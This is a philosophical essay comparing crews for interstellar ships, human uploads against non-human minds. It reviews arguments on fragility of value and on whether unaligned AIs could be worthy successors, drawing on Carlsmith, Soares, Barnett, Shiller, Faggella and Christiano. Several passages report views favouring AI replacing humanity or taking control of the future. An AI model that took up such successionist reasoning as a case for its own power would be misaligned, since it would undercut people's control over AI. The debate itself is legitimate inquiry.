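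The definition compares values after reflection, so it leaves open how far apart those values would be. Minds that start out different might all reach the same values, and then fragility wouldn't matter. If fragility is false, their values might also end up slightly different without it mattering much.

The usual reason for believing in fragility is a variant of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Among pupils who simply study, those with higher exam marks usually know more. But if someone considers every possible way to get the highest mark, the best method may be to steal the answers, and the mark is then no longer evidence of knowledge. As Carlsmith explains the reasoning, two sets of values, A and B, can likewise favour the same options when the choice is limited but different ones when the search is wide enough. The option that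 scores highest for A may then be no better for B than an arrangement of matter picked at random. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because its defenders still need to explain when and why A and B stop favouring the same options.

The more an AI's values differ from human values, the less intensely it has to optimise before the results are bad by human standards. A paperclip-maker's goal is so different from ours that even a half-hearted one would create little that humans care about. Values closer to ours would lead to different choices only in extreme decisions. Carlsmith also considers AIs that try to be helpful, harmless and honest but have slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. It is unclear how hard such AIs would have to pursue their ideas before the results became alarming.

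Many minds might never pursue their goals that hard. One that gets 99 per cent of what it wants from a single star system has little to gain from a whole galaxy. Others might follow rules about how to treat people, or have many aims that limit one another. Researchers have also tried to work out how a very capable mind could pursue its goals only mildly, but they have not settled on an answer.

Fragility is also more dangerous when a single set of values controls everything. Suppose a mind gets 99 units of what it wants from each star it devotes to bliss and one unit from each star it devotes to music, no matter how many stars it has already devoted to either. It values music, but it will devote every star to bliss. If a hundred minds instead had equal shares of the same stars, and one loved music above all, music would get one star in a hundred.

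Dividing control among several minds helps only if at least one of them has the value that would otherwise be missing. Carlsmith imagines one mind making staples, another thumbtacks and a third paperclips, which would be little comfort to a person who cares about none of them. Powerful minds might also strike a bargain and act as one. Many people feel that agents who have to live alongside each other produce something healthier than agents who each control a separate domain. Carlsmith thinks this idea deserves more work, but he has not yet seen a convincing account of why it would be true.

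The size of the difference also matters. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, wrote in *but exactly how complex and fragile* that the standard argument confused her, and Carlsmith credits her with noticing that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of "slightly different". The mind without boredom differs from us in only one respect, but it differs completely. A mind that gets bored more slowly than we do would be a better example of a slight difference. It might play a song ten thousand times before looking for another, where a human would play it a hundred times.

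Yudkowsky has also made the stronger claim that if you had an exact thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall rapidly. His three cases don't test this claim, because each removes something entirely.

### Why other people would be a danger too

The argument from Goodhart's law doesn't establish how small a difference in values must be to be safe. Carlsmith points out that people who agree that only bliss matters might still have slightly different ideas of the best bliss. Under intense optimisation, each would fill the universe with something the others considered nearly worthless.

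Carlsmith then extends the argument to changes within one person. Your own values may change a little when you read a book, fall in love or have indigestion. If any unreasoned change is fatal, you can trust only your present self with the future, and your values may have changed by the time you act. He doesn't hold this view, but uses it to show that people who fear AI values and trust human ones need to explain where the distrust stops.

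A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that the same fear would make ordinary population growth a threat. More people means more agents with different values and a smaller share of power for you, yet hardly anyone would feel better off in a world of 800 million people than in a world of eight billion. The comparison is good, but it depends on none of the eight billion controlling everything. Carlsmith warns that even a balance of power is not enough, because agents with good values need some of that power to protect those values.

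Being human therefore doesn't make the uploads safe. If one of them came to control every system the ship's descendants reached, the others might have as much to fear as they would from a stranger. Fragility favours the uploads over other crews only if humans' values are closer to one another than to anyone else's, and close enough that the remaining differences do little damage.

### Whether the parts of value multiply

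The fifth premise is that a future missing some parts of value is worth little even if it keeps the rest. Whether this is true depends on how the parts combine. Suppose value has twenty parts, and a crew's descendants realise each of them to 90 per cent. If overall value is the average of the parts, the future is worth 90 per cent of the ideal. If it is the product, the future is worth 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

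A third rule is the geometric mean, which multiplies the twenty scores and then takes the twentieth root. All figures in the table are percentages of the ideal:

| Future | Average | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty features at 99 | 99 | 82 | 99 |
| All twenty features at 90 | 90 | 12 | 90 |
| Nineteen at 100, one at 50 | 98 | 50 | 97 |
| Nineteen at 100, one at 1 | 95 | 1 | 79 |
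| Nineteen at 100, one at 0 | 95 | 0 | 0 |

The boredom case is a reason to doubt the average, which would give the endless replay a score of 95 per cent. It doesn't help us choose between the other two rules, since both give the replay zero, but those rules give very different scores to a crew that is slightly off in every respect. A person can agree with Yudkowsky that a future without any variety would be worthless and still think that a future with 90 per cent of each thing we value would be very good.

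In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill favour treating a future's value as something like the product of several factors. They compare the future to a life that goes well except for severe depression or chronic pain. Such a life may be closer in quality to an ordinary life than to the best ones. In their toy model, value is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected average is 0.5, but the expected product is about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above about 0.48.

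These figures depend heavily on the factors being independent. If all five rose and fell together, the expected product would be about 0.17, and the chance of scoring above 0.5 would rise from less than one in a thousand to about one in eight. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A crew that cares about others' welfare is more likely to respect their freedom and to prevent cruelty, so one good trait can raise several scores.

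Moorhouse and MacAskill count a future as half as valuable as the best one if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best one and extinction. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to live almost as they like, at peace, and surrounded by restored nature. Anyone who says this utopia is worth less than half of the best future must prefer the coin toss to having the utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitively obvious, but conclude that on most plausible moral views, a future can easily fall far short of the best.

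Part of the shortfall would come from settling too few galaxies, whatever the crew's character. On views that count value in proportion to the resources used, a perfect society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible in the reachable universe, which contains about 20 billion galaxies. How people use each galaxy also tends to matter a great deal on these views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others, much as a few experiences in a life can matter more than years of ordinary ones. They accept that some views with an upper limit on value are easier to satisfy, but find those views implausible.

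In the same essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that people are living through a moral catastrophe now, as people did when slavery was normal, and they cite the tens of billions of farm animals that live in misery each year. Their list of ways to ruin the future includes losing touch with human values and drifting into worthlessness, but also keeping the values of the early twenty-first century and missing all later moral progress. If value does multiply, a crew with human faults could lose most of it too. The multiplicative model is therefore a reason to get the travellers' values right, which could mean making them less like ours.

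A target can be narrow and still likely to be hit if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay from the same research organisation, notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because designers aimed for them. The builders of the ships can likewise aim for variety or kindness, if they know what to aim for and how to build it.

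### Soares's ranking of futures

Soares ranks who would do best with the reachable universe. He puts humans helped by a superintelligence that pursues what they would ideally want first. Humans who somehow never build advanced AI or greatly increase their own intelligence come second, far below. A random alien species acting on its own idealised values comes third, after another large drop, and AI whose makers failed to give it the right values comes last. Soares expects the best future to contain minds very unlike ours and thinks unaided human brains would waste much of what is possible, so his ranking is not simply a preference for the human species.

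He doubts that unaided humans would keep control for long. He gives a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower them, 30 per cent that an AI built by aliens would, and 20 per cent that they would stay in charge. For that last case he gives odds for how things would go. The percentages below come from dividing each number by the total of 73:

| Outcome if unaided humans keep control | Odds | Per cent |
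|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of the possible value | 10 | 14 |
| Less, but as good as filling space with splendid human civilisations | 50 | 68 |
| Less, but as good as filling it with fairly happy lives of 2022 | 2 | 3 |
| Less, but no worse than empty space, with much conscious experience | 5 | 7 |
| The same, with little or no conscious experience | 5 | 7 |
| Worse than empty space | 1 | 1 |
| About as bad as is physically possible | About 0 | About 0 |

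Soares warns that all his figures are rough, unstable and off the cuff, and do not come from a quantitative model. He published them because he thinks even shaky numbers are more informative than words like "likely". They show his optimism about people but aren't evidence that it is justified.

Soares's reasons for the ranking are more useful than the numbers. Evolution shaped aliens as it shaped us, so they are more likely than AIs to care about some of the same things we do, such as offspring or companions. Companies train AIs mainly to perform well, so there is less reason to expect overlap. Soares acknowledges that overlap can also make things worse, since aliens who care about suffering might enjoy causing it, but he expects it to help on balance. If he is right about aliens, they would achieve only a small fraction of what humans could, and *r* in the earlier calculation would be far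 below the value near 1 that Riché considered.

The last drop, from aliens to AI, depends heavily on a guess about consciousness. Soares is about 90 per cent confident that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. To show that power doesn't require experience, he imagines a time machine that tries random actions and resets the universe until a chosen outcome occurs. It would produce astonishing results without thinking. The example shows that power without experience is conceivable, but nobody can build such a machine, and minds that have to plan and learn might need experience.

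### Whether unaligned AIs might do as well

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett rejects the idea that a future run by AIs without human preferences would be nearly worthless. He argues from total utilitarianism, the view that the best future has the greatest total of happiness or satisfied preferences. On that view, whether the preferences are human doesn't matter in itself. A future run by humans might be better only if humans were more likely than AIs to be conscious or to create other conscious beings, and Barnett doubts both.

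Barnett thinks that consciousness probably arises in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, yet our last common ancestor with them was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in the two lines, it may not be a rare accident. Even strange goals could then lead to happiness. A person can enjoy getting a luxury watch, and he sees no reason why a conscious AI couldn't enjoy making a paperclip just as much. This challenges the second premise, because the happiness would exist even though nobody had set out to create it.

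Barnett also thinks humans are poor utilitarians. They seldom want to add happy beings to the world for those beings' own sake, and they breed most of their animals for food. They would rather preserve wild habitats than fill them with data centres full of happy minds. AIs trained on human writing would share many of our moral concepts and might lack some of these inclinations. He concludes that, by utilitarian standards, the value of giving AIs human preferences is uncertain and perhaps close to neutral. But he believes doing so is clearly valuable for people alive now and for anyone who cares about preserving the species.

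Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, replied that most happiness in the far future would come from agents who set out to create it. If deliberate effort produced a thousand times as much happiness per unit of energy as ordinary economic activity produces by accident, a society that spent 1 per cent of its energy on that effort would get about ten times as much happiness from it as from everything else. Even a small minority of altruists would then matter more than what the majority buys. Barnett answered that an AI that made itself intensely happy for selfish reasons would count just as much. Greenblatt thought selfish agents would create far fewer happy beings, since they have little reason to make anyone but themselves happy.

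Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, offered a simple model. Imagine a million possible sets of values, of which humanity holds a thousand, including Shah's own. An AI that weighted all human values equally would give his a weight of one in a thousand. An AI that held *S* sets, chosen independently of humanity's, would have a chance of *S* in a million of including his, and would then give his a weight of 1/*S*. The expected weight of his values would therefore be one in a million whatever *S* is, a thousand times lower than with the first AI.

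Barnett replied that the same reasoning should make us dread our grandchildren, whose values will also differ from ours. Utilitarianism may not last even among humans, since hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. Shah answered that he shares much more background with future people than with an unrelated AI. But in the model, the AI's values are a fresh draw from the million, whereas Barnett expects training on human writing to make values like ours more likely. They mostly disagree about how large that effect would be.

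They also disagree about feelings. An animal's brain both feels pain and learns from it. In the most common way of training AIs, a separate process adjusts the system, which never receives the reward as something it could feel. Shah therefore gave about a 20 per cent chance that evolution needed pleasure and pain for reasons that don't apply to AI, though he called that number very made-up.

Barnett's case is enough to show that a mind without human values need not leave the universe empty. It is less reassuring to someone who also cares about friendship or variety, because by its standard a galaxy of solitary minds that all make paperclips would be a success if they enjoyed the work.

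### The kind strangers and the contented minds

Barnett and his critics argue mostly about whether AIs would feel anything. The design claim assumes that the travellers are sentient, which settles that question and rules out the future Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, in which nobody is left to enjoy anything. The argument from lost value must therefore rest on the travellers lacking something other than sentience.

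Suppose again that value has twenty equally important features. The kind strangers might lack music, romance and family life but have the other seventeen, so they average 85 per cent. The contented minds might have only sentience and pleasure, so they average 10 per cent. If we multiply the scores instead of averaging them, both groups get zero. The case against the kind strangers therefore depends on multiplying, which is hard to believe is right for the features they lack. A monk who was born deaf has no music, romance or children, but few people would call his life worthless. A whole galaxy without music would be a greater loss, but its inhabitants would still have one another's company and a great deal to discover.

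The third premise also fails for much of what the strangers have. They want others to fare well, so by Yudkowsky's own reasoning someone would be there to promote welfare. If they also seek new things and care whether their discoveries are real, they are close to the strange civilisation he says he would welcome. The description of their ship doesn't guarantee either trait, so the builders would have to include both.

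The strangers could still be wrong about what is good for others. Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasant experiences, of getting what you want, or of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these theories have similar practical implications today but would have very different ones for a civilisation that could design new beings. If one stranger controlled everything and believed that only pleasure mattered, it might, out of kindness, fill the galaxy with minds that repeat a single pleasure for ever, and the second ship would end up like the third. A crew of many strangers who asked others what they wanted, and took the answers seriously, would be much less likely to do this. Fragility is therefore a good reason for builders to specify kindness very carefully, but not much reason for them to send humans instead.

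The contented minds closely resemble Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, and they also lack friends. In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar case, in which copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure fill the galaxies. They call this a likely tragedy compared with the more varied future that could have existed, even though everyone in it is happy. Someone who follows Sidgwick in valuing only happiness will reject the first premise and see no tragedy.

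People who value many things can't dismiss her by citing the average of 10 per cent, because that figure assumes both ships hold equal amounts of pleasure. If simple minds could produce thirty times as much pleasure from the same energy, and pleasure simply added to the total, the third ship would rank above the first even if pleasure were only one of twenty features. To rank it lower, they have to say that pleasure is worth less without variety or company, so that more of it can't make up for what is missing. Most people probably believe something like this. They would have to deny that the millionth replay of a perfect evening adds as much to the world as the first.

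## The argument that successors need not share human values

Minds could in principle have variety, company and kindness without sharing human values. People who would hand the future to such minds give three main reasons, often together. Some think artificial beings could live better lives than humans can. Some expect wiser minds to work out for themselves what is good. Others think intelligence should keep growing, no matter who has it. These reasons have different weaknesses, and they don't all favour sending the same kind of mind.

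### Making way for better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues from welfare. He thinks that once people can design artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours and use resources more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the resources to them. His reasons are these:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, love and creativity.
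2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, callousness and arbitrary bias.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives in artificial beings than in humans.
4. If we can make later generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we ought to, even when our choice changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out at a low cost to the people alive at the time.
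6. So humanity should make way for artificial successors.

Shiller doesn't want anyone to be forced or killed. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims only that replacing ourselves is the good and decent thing for our species to do. He leaves open whether it is a duty, and allows that people may have a right to go on having children.

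The moral case depends mostly on premise 4, which Shiller derives from a principle that few people reject, that we should not benefit ourselves slightly if doing so lowers the wellbeing of future generations by far more. Suppose we keep warming the climate because it is profitable. Our policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who later suffer from the heat would never have existed under a different policy. They can't complain that we made them worse off, but most people still think we acted wrongly. If so, it must be because we chose a future with less wellbeing over one with more. Shiller argues that if we have this reason not to lower future wellbeing, we have equal reason to raise it. He adds that most large policies have both good and bad effects on the far future, so if only the bad effects counted, we could adopt hardly any of them.

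Shiller also answers the objection to replacing humans that struggle gives human life its depth. He grants that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless, but says designers could give artificial creatures obstacles too. He adds that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given humans exactly the right amount of disease and misery, and that nobody teaches their children to manage money badly so that becoming solvent later will mean more. Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial minds could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

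His answer to people who would rather improve humans works better on Earth than in space. He says that repairing an old design is harder than building a new one, and that even perfected humans would need food and a lot of room. Uploaded humans would need no farmland, but their makers would still have to find and remove the bad tempers and prejudices copied from the original brains, which could be very difficult.

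Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019) objects that humans have been improving their lives by artificial means since they invented language, so they did not need to wait for AI. This is true, but it doesn't answer Shiller, because language improved human lives and he is asking whether other beings should have the resources instead. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) questions the related argument that people should become posthuman because posthumans would be better off, which he considers the only morally compelling reason to do so.

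Premise 5 is easier to attack than Shiller allows. He considers whether the last humans would feel despair or loneliness, but people also care about what happens after they die. A woman who has spent her life keeping a language alive loses something important if nobody will ever speak it again, even if she dies in comfort. Like Singer, Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a prejudice, so he could reply that we should disregard her loss, as we disregard a racist's distress at integration. His argument would then depend on whether caring about humanity is that kind of prejudice. *Why I am not a successionist* takes the opposite view, preferring a future with our actual descendants even if it contains less total wellbeing.

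In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that our lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue in the universe after we die, and that artificial offspring could live such lives. This is a reason to want successors who resemble us at least in part, whereas Shiller's argument would apply however strange they were, as long as they lived well.

The objection that successors would displace existing people largely disappears when the destination is a lifeless star system. Suppose a ship has enough power to run either 1,000 uploads, whose lives are worth 60 units each, or 1,000 kind strangers, whose lives are worth 80. The strangers would have 20,000 more units of wellbeing in total, and sending them instead would take no land or energy from anyone on Earth. Someone who still wants to send the uploads must argue that their human character justifies giving up that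 wellbeing, or that the figures leave out something important.

But the successors Shiller argues for have human goodness. He imagines them as deeply caring, loyal, respectful, wise and good-humoured, so he would keep most of what people admire in humans, but not the species. He also says that filling the Earth with identical creatures would lose something of value, however good their lives were. His argument could support the contented minds only if wellbeing consisted entirely of pleasure, which he doesn't assume.

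### Whether wiser minds would find what is good

Shiller's designers have to know what a good life is before they build anything. Other people hope that wiser minds will find this out for us, and their argument depends on moral realism:

1. Some things are good whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. Sufficiently wise minds would discover what those things are, whether or not they started with human values.
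3. Minds that discovered what is good would pursue it.
4. So a future run by wise minds would be good, even if they had no human values.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends a careful version of this argument. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions once people have tested them thoroughly. Philosophers still disagree about questions on which nearly all future value may depend. Some think the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing, so a vast number of lives barely worth living could be the best outcome. Others think a new life improves the world only if it is better than some minimum level, and they could regard the same outcome as worse than nothing. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10 per cent of the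 value of the best world, and that a world nobody steered by any moral view would have less than 10 per cent of that, or under 1 per cent of the best.

Premise 2 treats ethics as a subject in which any clever mind can make progress. In mathematics, minds with very different tastes can check the same proof, but nobody has a comparable way to check a moral claim. Philosophers mostly test their theories against judgements about particular cases, such as that torturing a child is wrong. A mind that began with different judgements might reason just as carefully and reach different conclusions, and one with none would have little to test its theories against.

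Realists can reply that a sentient mind that has been in pain knows what pain is like and may see that it is bad. It could then conclude, as Sidgwick did, that equal pain is just as bad for anyone else. This is probably the best route from intelligence to morality without human values, but the contented minds would have trouble taking it, since they have never been in pain.

### A mind that knows and doesn't care

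A mind could also learn what is good and not act on it. Suppose a mind can answer any ethical question correctly. When the processor next to it starts to fail, it says that helping its neighbour would be good, but it goes back to enjoying itself instead of helping.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe this mind. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe an act is good without feeling any pull to do it, so they can say the mind knows what is good and doesn't care. Internalists think a real moral judgement always motivates to some degree. They would say the mind has only learned what people call good, much as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids.

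Internalism, the view that moral knowledge always comes with motivation, does little to help the neighbour. If it is true, a mind that can't be motivated by morality will never have moral knowledge, however intelligent it is, so its builders would still have to make a mind that can be. If externalism is true, they would have to supply the motivation separately.

Realists can answer that reasons can motivate on their own. A rational person who notices that two of her beliefs contradict each other normally feels some pressure to give one up, and perhaps anyone who really understood another's pain would feel similar pressure to stop it. Nobody has shown that every possible mind would respond this way. The evidence from humans is mixed, since some people stop eating meat after hearing an argument about animal suffering, while others accept the argument and continue.

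Bentham's Bulldog similarly expects that most people would ignore reliable advice about what they ought to do if it differed from what they wanted, and gives this as a reason to trust AIs instead. But these people would know what they ought to do and not care, and an AI could have the same fault. Bentham's Bulldog avoids this problem by asking for AIs that are virtuous and want to find moral truths, so their makers would have to give them those motives.

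Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. *Balancing safety and waste* finds the thesis hard to deny but notes that it concerns only what is possible. Intelligent minds might still tend to have good goals, just as tall people tend to weigh more even though a tall person can be light. The essay adds that relying on such a tendency would be a terrible plan.

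Some people worry that even well-motivated minds would discover moral truths that humans found horrible. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if there are objective values, we should pursue them even when they conflict with our wishes, and that if there are none, reflective AIs would produce an improved version of human values. The second claim assumes too much, because without objective values, a mind that reflected on its values would improve whatever values it started with. It would improve ours only if it had started with similar values or cared about what we want.

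The essay also proposes a bargain in which present human values would govern the space around us while distant regions produced as much value as possible. People who mainly want humans to keep a home could accept this. It offers less to those who believe human goodness makes the whole universe better, because human values would not govern most of it.

### Whether better reasoners would count for more

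Wiser minds might seem to have a stronger claim to the future, even apart from what they would do with it. A being has moral standing if its interests matter for its own sake. Most philosophers think that no being has higher moral standing than humans, but Eric Schwitzgebel considers how one might in *Superhuman Moral Standing*.

A successor might have more of whatever gives humans their moral standing. If this is the capacity for pleasure and pain, a being that could feel vastly more of both might count for more than a human. If it is the ability to reason about duties, a far better moral reasoner might count for more. A successor might also have some valuable capacity that humans can't imagine, just as a sea turtle can't imagine cryptocurrency. Some minds might also be impossible to count. A mind that could split into a hundred copies and merge again might deserve the consideration due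 to one person, a hundred people, or some number in between.

Ranking beings by their capacities conflicts with how we treat humans, since we don't give extra consideration to people who reason better or have stronger feelings. Schwitzgebel suggests that moral standing may depend on passing a threshold, in which case a brilliant moral reasoner would be our equal. He allows for possible exceptions if a being surpassed humans so far that it differed in kind, or if its richer experiences gave it more at stake in practice.

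The question matters because resources are limited. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) reports the worry that beings with superhuman moral standing could have a legitimate claim to most of these resources, even at humanity's expense. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) examines how giving moral weight to every being that might be sentient could override human interests.

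But these claims would belong to beings that already exist. Nobody has to create a being just because it would have great standing. Higher standing also wouldn't make a mind kinder. A superb moral reasoner could have an enormous capacity for suffering, which would give it a strong claim not to be hurt. It would still be a terrible choice to run a galaxy if it never acted on its moral reasoning.

### The growth of intelligence

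Other people welcome artificial successors because they think the growth of complexity and intelligence in the universe is good and should continue. Matter formed stars and planets, life appeared, and life eventually produced minds. On this view, humans should let AIs carry this growth further if AIs are better able to.

The idea that it could be desirable for AIs to replace humans is several decades old. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* credits it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, in 1988, and to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in 1994. More recently, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, has argued that succession by AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting it. Even if he is right that it is inevitable, it might not be good, and people could still have reason to care how and when it happens,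 as they do with death.

The cosmologist Martin Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone between life shaped by natural selection and life designed by artificial minds. Faggella says in *Martin Rees*, a podcast episode about successors, that Rees thinks losing our species would be less tragic than missing the chance to start a much more diverse and potent future. The episode's subtitle adds that we should step aside provided the successors are conscious.

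Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to turn these ideas into a movement. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on what he calls a "worthy successor". Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and staff from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

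Faggella uses "worthy successor" to mean an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. His podcast The Trajectory describes such minds as posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future". In his talk, he compared consciousness, in which he includes the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame, and humanity to a torch that happens to carry it. A successor would therefore have to keep consciousness alive and take it further than we can, by creating bliss and kinds of moral value that humans could never imagine. He doesn't welcome every kind of succession, and in a January 2026 conversation for NonZero Newsletter (2026), he and the writer Robert Wright discussed which kinds to avoid.

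Over drinks after the symposium, other guests gave Samuel different reasons. A biologist wanted AI to work out how humans could merge with it, and then to control its own evolution, although he expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher at a large AI company didn't mind if no humans survived. He said AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. If training on human writing is enough for that, the human spirit would live on in the unfeeling machines too.

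Samuel, like Williams, denies that there is a cosmic standpoint from which to rank species. In her view, value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to humans. This is a good reply to people who defer to such a standpoint, but it is less effective against Faggella, because the lives of conscious successors could be valuable to the successors themselves. Her objection does support the view that humans may judge successors by human standards, which could include that successors should live well.

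The weakest version of the argument from growth treats the trend towards more intelligent systems as a guide to what is good. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), describes the movement as a "meta-religion" that has faith in the universe's drive towards such systems, according to Vox. But a trend can continue without being good. The universe is also spreading out and cooling, and hardly anyone thinks we should help it do so. If complexity were valuable for its own sake, adding working parts to a torture machine would make it better.

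Rees and Faggella have a stronger case because they want the successors to be conscious. But intelligence then matters mainly as a way to create more and richer experience, and a brilliant mind that felt nothing would not be an acceptable successor. This makes their argument similar to Shiller's, with more emphasis on novelty. Both arguments face the problem that people disagree about which experiences are worth having.

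On The Trajectory, Joe Carlsmith proposed a different kind of successor, a civilisation that becomes wiser rather than a single mind. He treats AIs as tools that could help people think more clearly and find out what is really good. Intelligence would still grow, but nobody would have to decide in advance that humans should be replaced.

### When handing over would be good

Paul Christiano, who argued that kindness is likely in other minds, asked in a 2018 post when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He calls an AI unaligned if it isn't trying to do what people want. He was thinking mainly about what such an AI would do with the rest of the universe, and less about what would happen to people on Earth.

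Christiano defines a good successor as an AI he would rather give control of the world than take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI's future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to achieve more than 90 per cent of what an aligned AI would. The standard is higher if other civilisations would take our place. With the earlier figures of 0.8 for *q* and 0.5 for *r*, extinction would leave a future worth 0.4, and the gamble would be worth 0.94.

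He guessed that, on average, unaligned AIs would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one. He said more thought could lower this estimate to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. An average unaligned AI would therefore fall far short of his standard, though some might meet it.

People often confuse whether such an AI can suffer, which would give us reason to care how we treat it, with whether it wants good things to happen. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* lists this distinction among Christiano's main claims. It would be wrong to torture a tyrant, because he can suffer, but his capacity to suffer is no reason to give him an army. Christiano thinks an AI's wishes matter more for the distant future than its experiences, because its wishes determine what happens everywhere it goes. He fears that companies will make AIs very good at seeming sympathetic,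 and that people who hesitate to trust them will look like monsters.

Christiano also doubts that we should think of AIs as our children. Humans create corporations too, and he finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, suspects that people expect little from unaligned AIs because they picture a machine making paperclips. Christiano's example avoids that stereotype because companies already exist and employ many decent people. Even so, few people would want a galaxy devoted to corporate goals.

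Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, mainly because of the golden rule. He wants to help people who can never repay him because he would want their help if their positions were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. If an AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as humanity, he would find it hard to say why humans rather than the AI should keep the universe. He doubts that a small difference, such as having evolved on planets 10 per cent smaller than ours, would make the lives of a simulated world's inhabitants worth much less.

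He illustrates this with a plan he calls completely insane. People simulate the evolution of life until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, and then test whether its members are nice. If they pass, people show them the real world and give them control. To count as nice, a civilisation must be willing to hand control to a simulated civilisation in the same way, rather than take a 10 per cent risk of extinction. It must also check that the simulated civilisation is nice, because otherwise it could hand its world to anyone. If all nice civilisations followed the plan, they would in effect swap worlds, and none of them would have to take the risk. If only one civilisation in ten passed the test, people would need to run about ten simulations to find one that did.

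The plan has obvious problems besides the computing power. The simulated people might pretend to be nice, and their evolution could involve as much suffering as ours did. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* points out that "nice" is hard to define even among humans, and asks whether a civilisation with no visible art would count. A reader of Christiano's post argued that anyone willing to trust such a civilisation must already expect it to share some of their values. This seems right, but the shared values could be few. The test is for fairness towards strangers and a willingness to give up power, and a civilisation could pass it without liking our music.

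Even if people knew how to build a good unaligned successor, Christiano would rather they built an aligned AI. They could then take time to decide whether to hand over control, which they probably couldn't get back once they gave it up. He sees a good successor as a fallback in case alignment proves too hard. Builders of interstellar ships have the same reason for caution, because no one on Earth could easily replace a crew after launch.

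### Which crews these arguments would send

These arguments favour crews that live well, find out what is good or extend what minds can do, and the crews of the four ships do so to different degrees. Few of the arguments favour a crew merely because it lacks human values. The table leaves out the uploads, but any of the arguments could also support sending them if the uploads did well enough.

| What should fill the future | Kind strangers | Contented minds | Unfeeling machines |
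|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure alone | Only if they feel the most | Yes, if they feel the most | No |
| Good lives with friendship and achievement | Yes, if they have both | No | No |
| Whatever wise minds discover to be good | Yes, if they inquire and act on the answer | Only if pleasure is the answer | Only as a means |
| Intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New kinds of experience | Yes | Hardly | No |

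The kind strangers do best because they already want others to fare well, a motive that the argument from moral discovery can't guarantee. They would also have a good chance of passing Christiano's test if they were fair to beings outside their ship and didn't give power to anyone who asked. If they spent centuries studying magnetic fields, they might have experiences no human has had, as Faggella hopes. Their lack of human tastes therefore isn't a reason to keep them at home, though none of this makes them better than uploads who were equally kind, happy and curious.

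The case for filling a world with contented minds depends on the claim that only pleasure matters. Sidgwick accepted that claim, so other wise and well-meaning minds might too, and kind strangers who accepted it might fill their new home with contented minds. People who find this outcome terrible can't rely on moral discovery to prevent it. They have to argue that the strangers would be wrong, or that a crew should not act on such a conclusion while others reasonably disagree.

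People who value intelligence for its own sake have no basis for choosing among the ships, since all four crews are equally capable. Their argument is the only one in the table under which the unfeeling machines are fully acceptable. Musk's post, read on its own, fits this argument.

Machines that feel nothing can be defended in other ways. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) base moral status on two capacities that the political philosopher John Rawls attributed to persons: a sense of justice and a conception of the good. On their approach, an AI's moral status need not depend on whether it is sentient. The machines on the fourth ship only mine, build and spread, so their builders would have to give them both capacities for this defense to apply. Even then, moral status would affect how others should treat the machines, but it would not settle whether a galaxy of them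 was better than an empty one.

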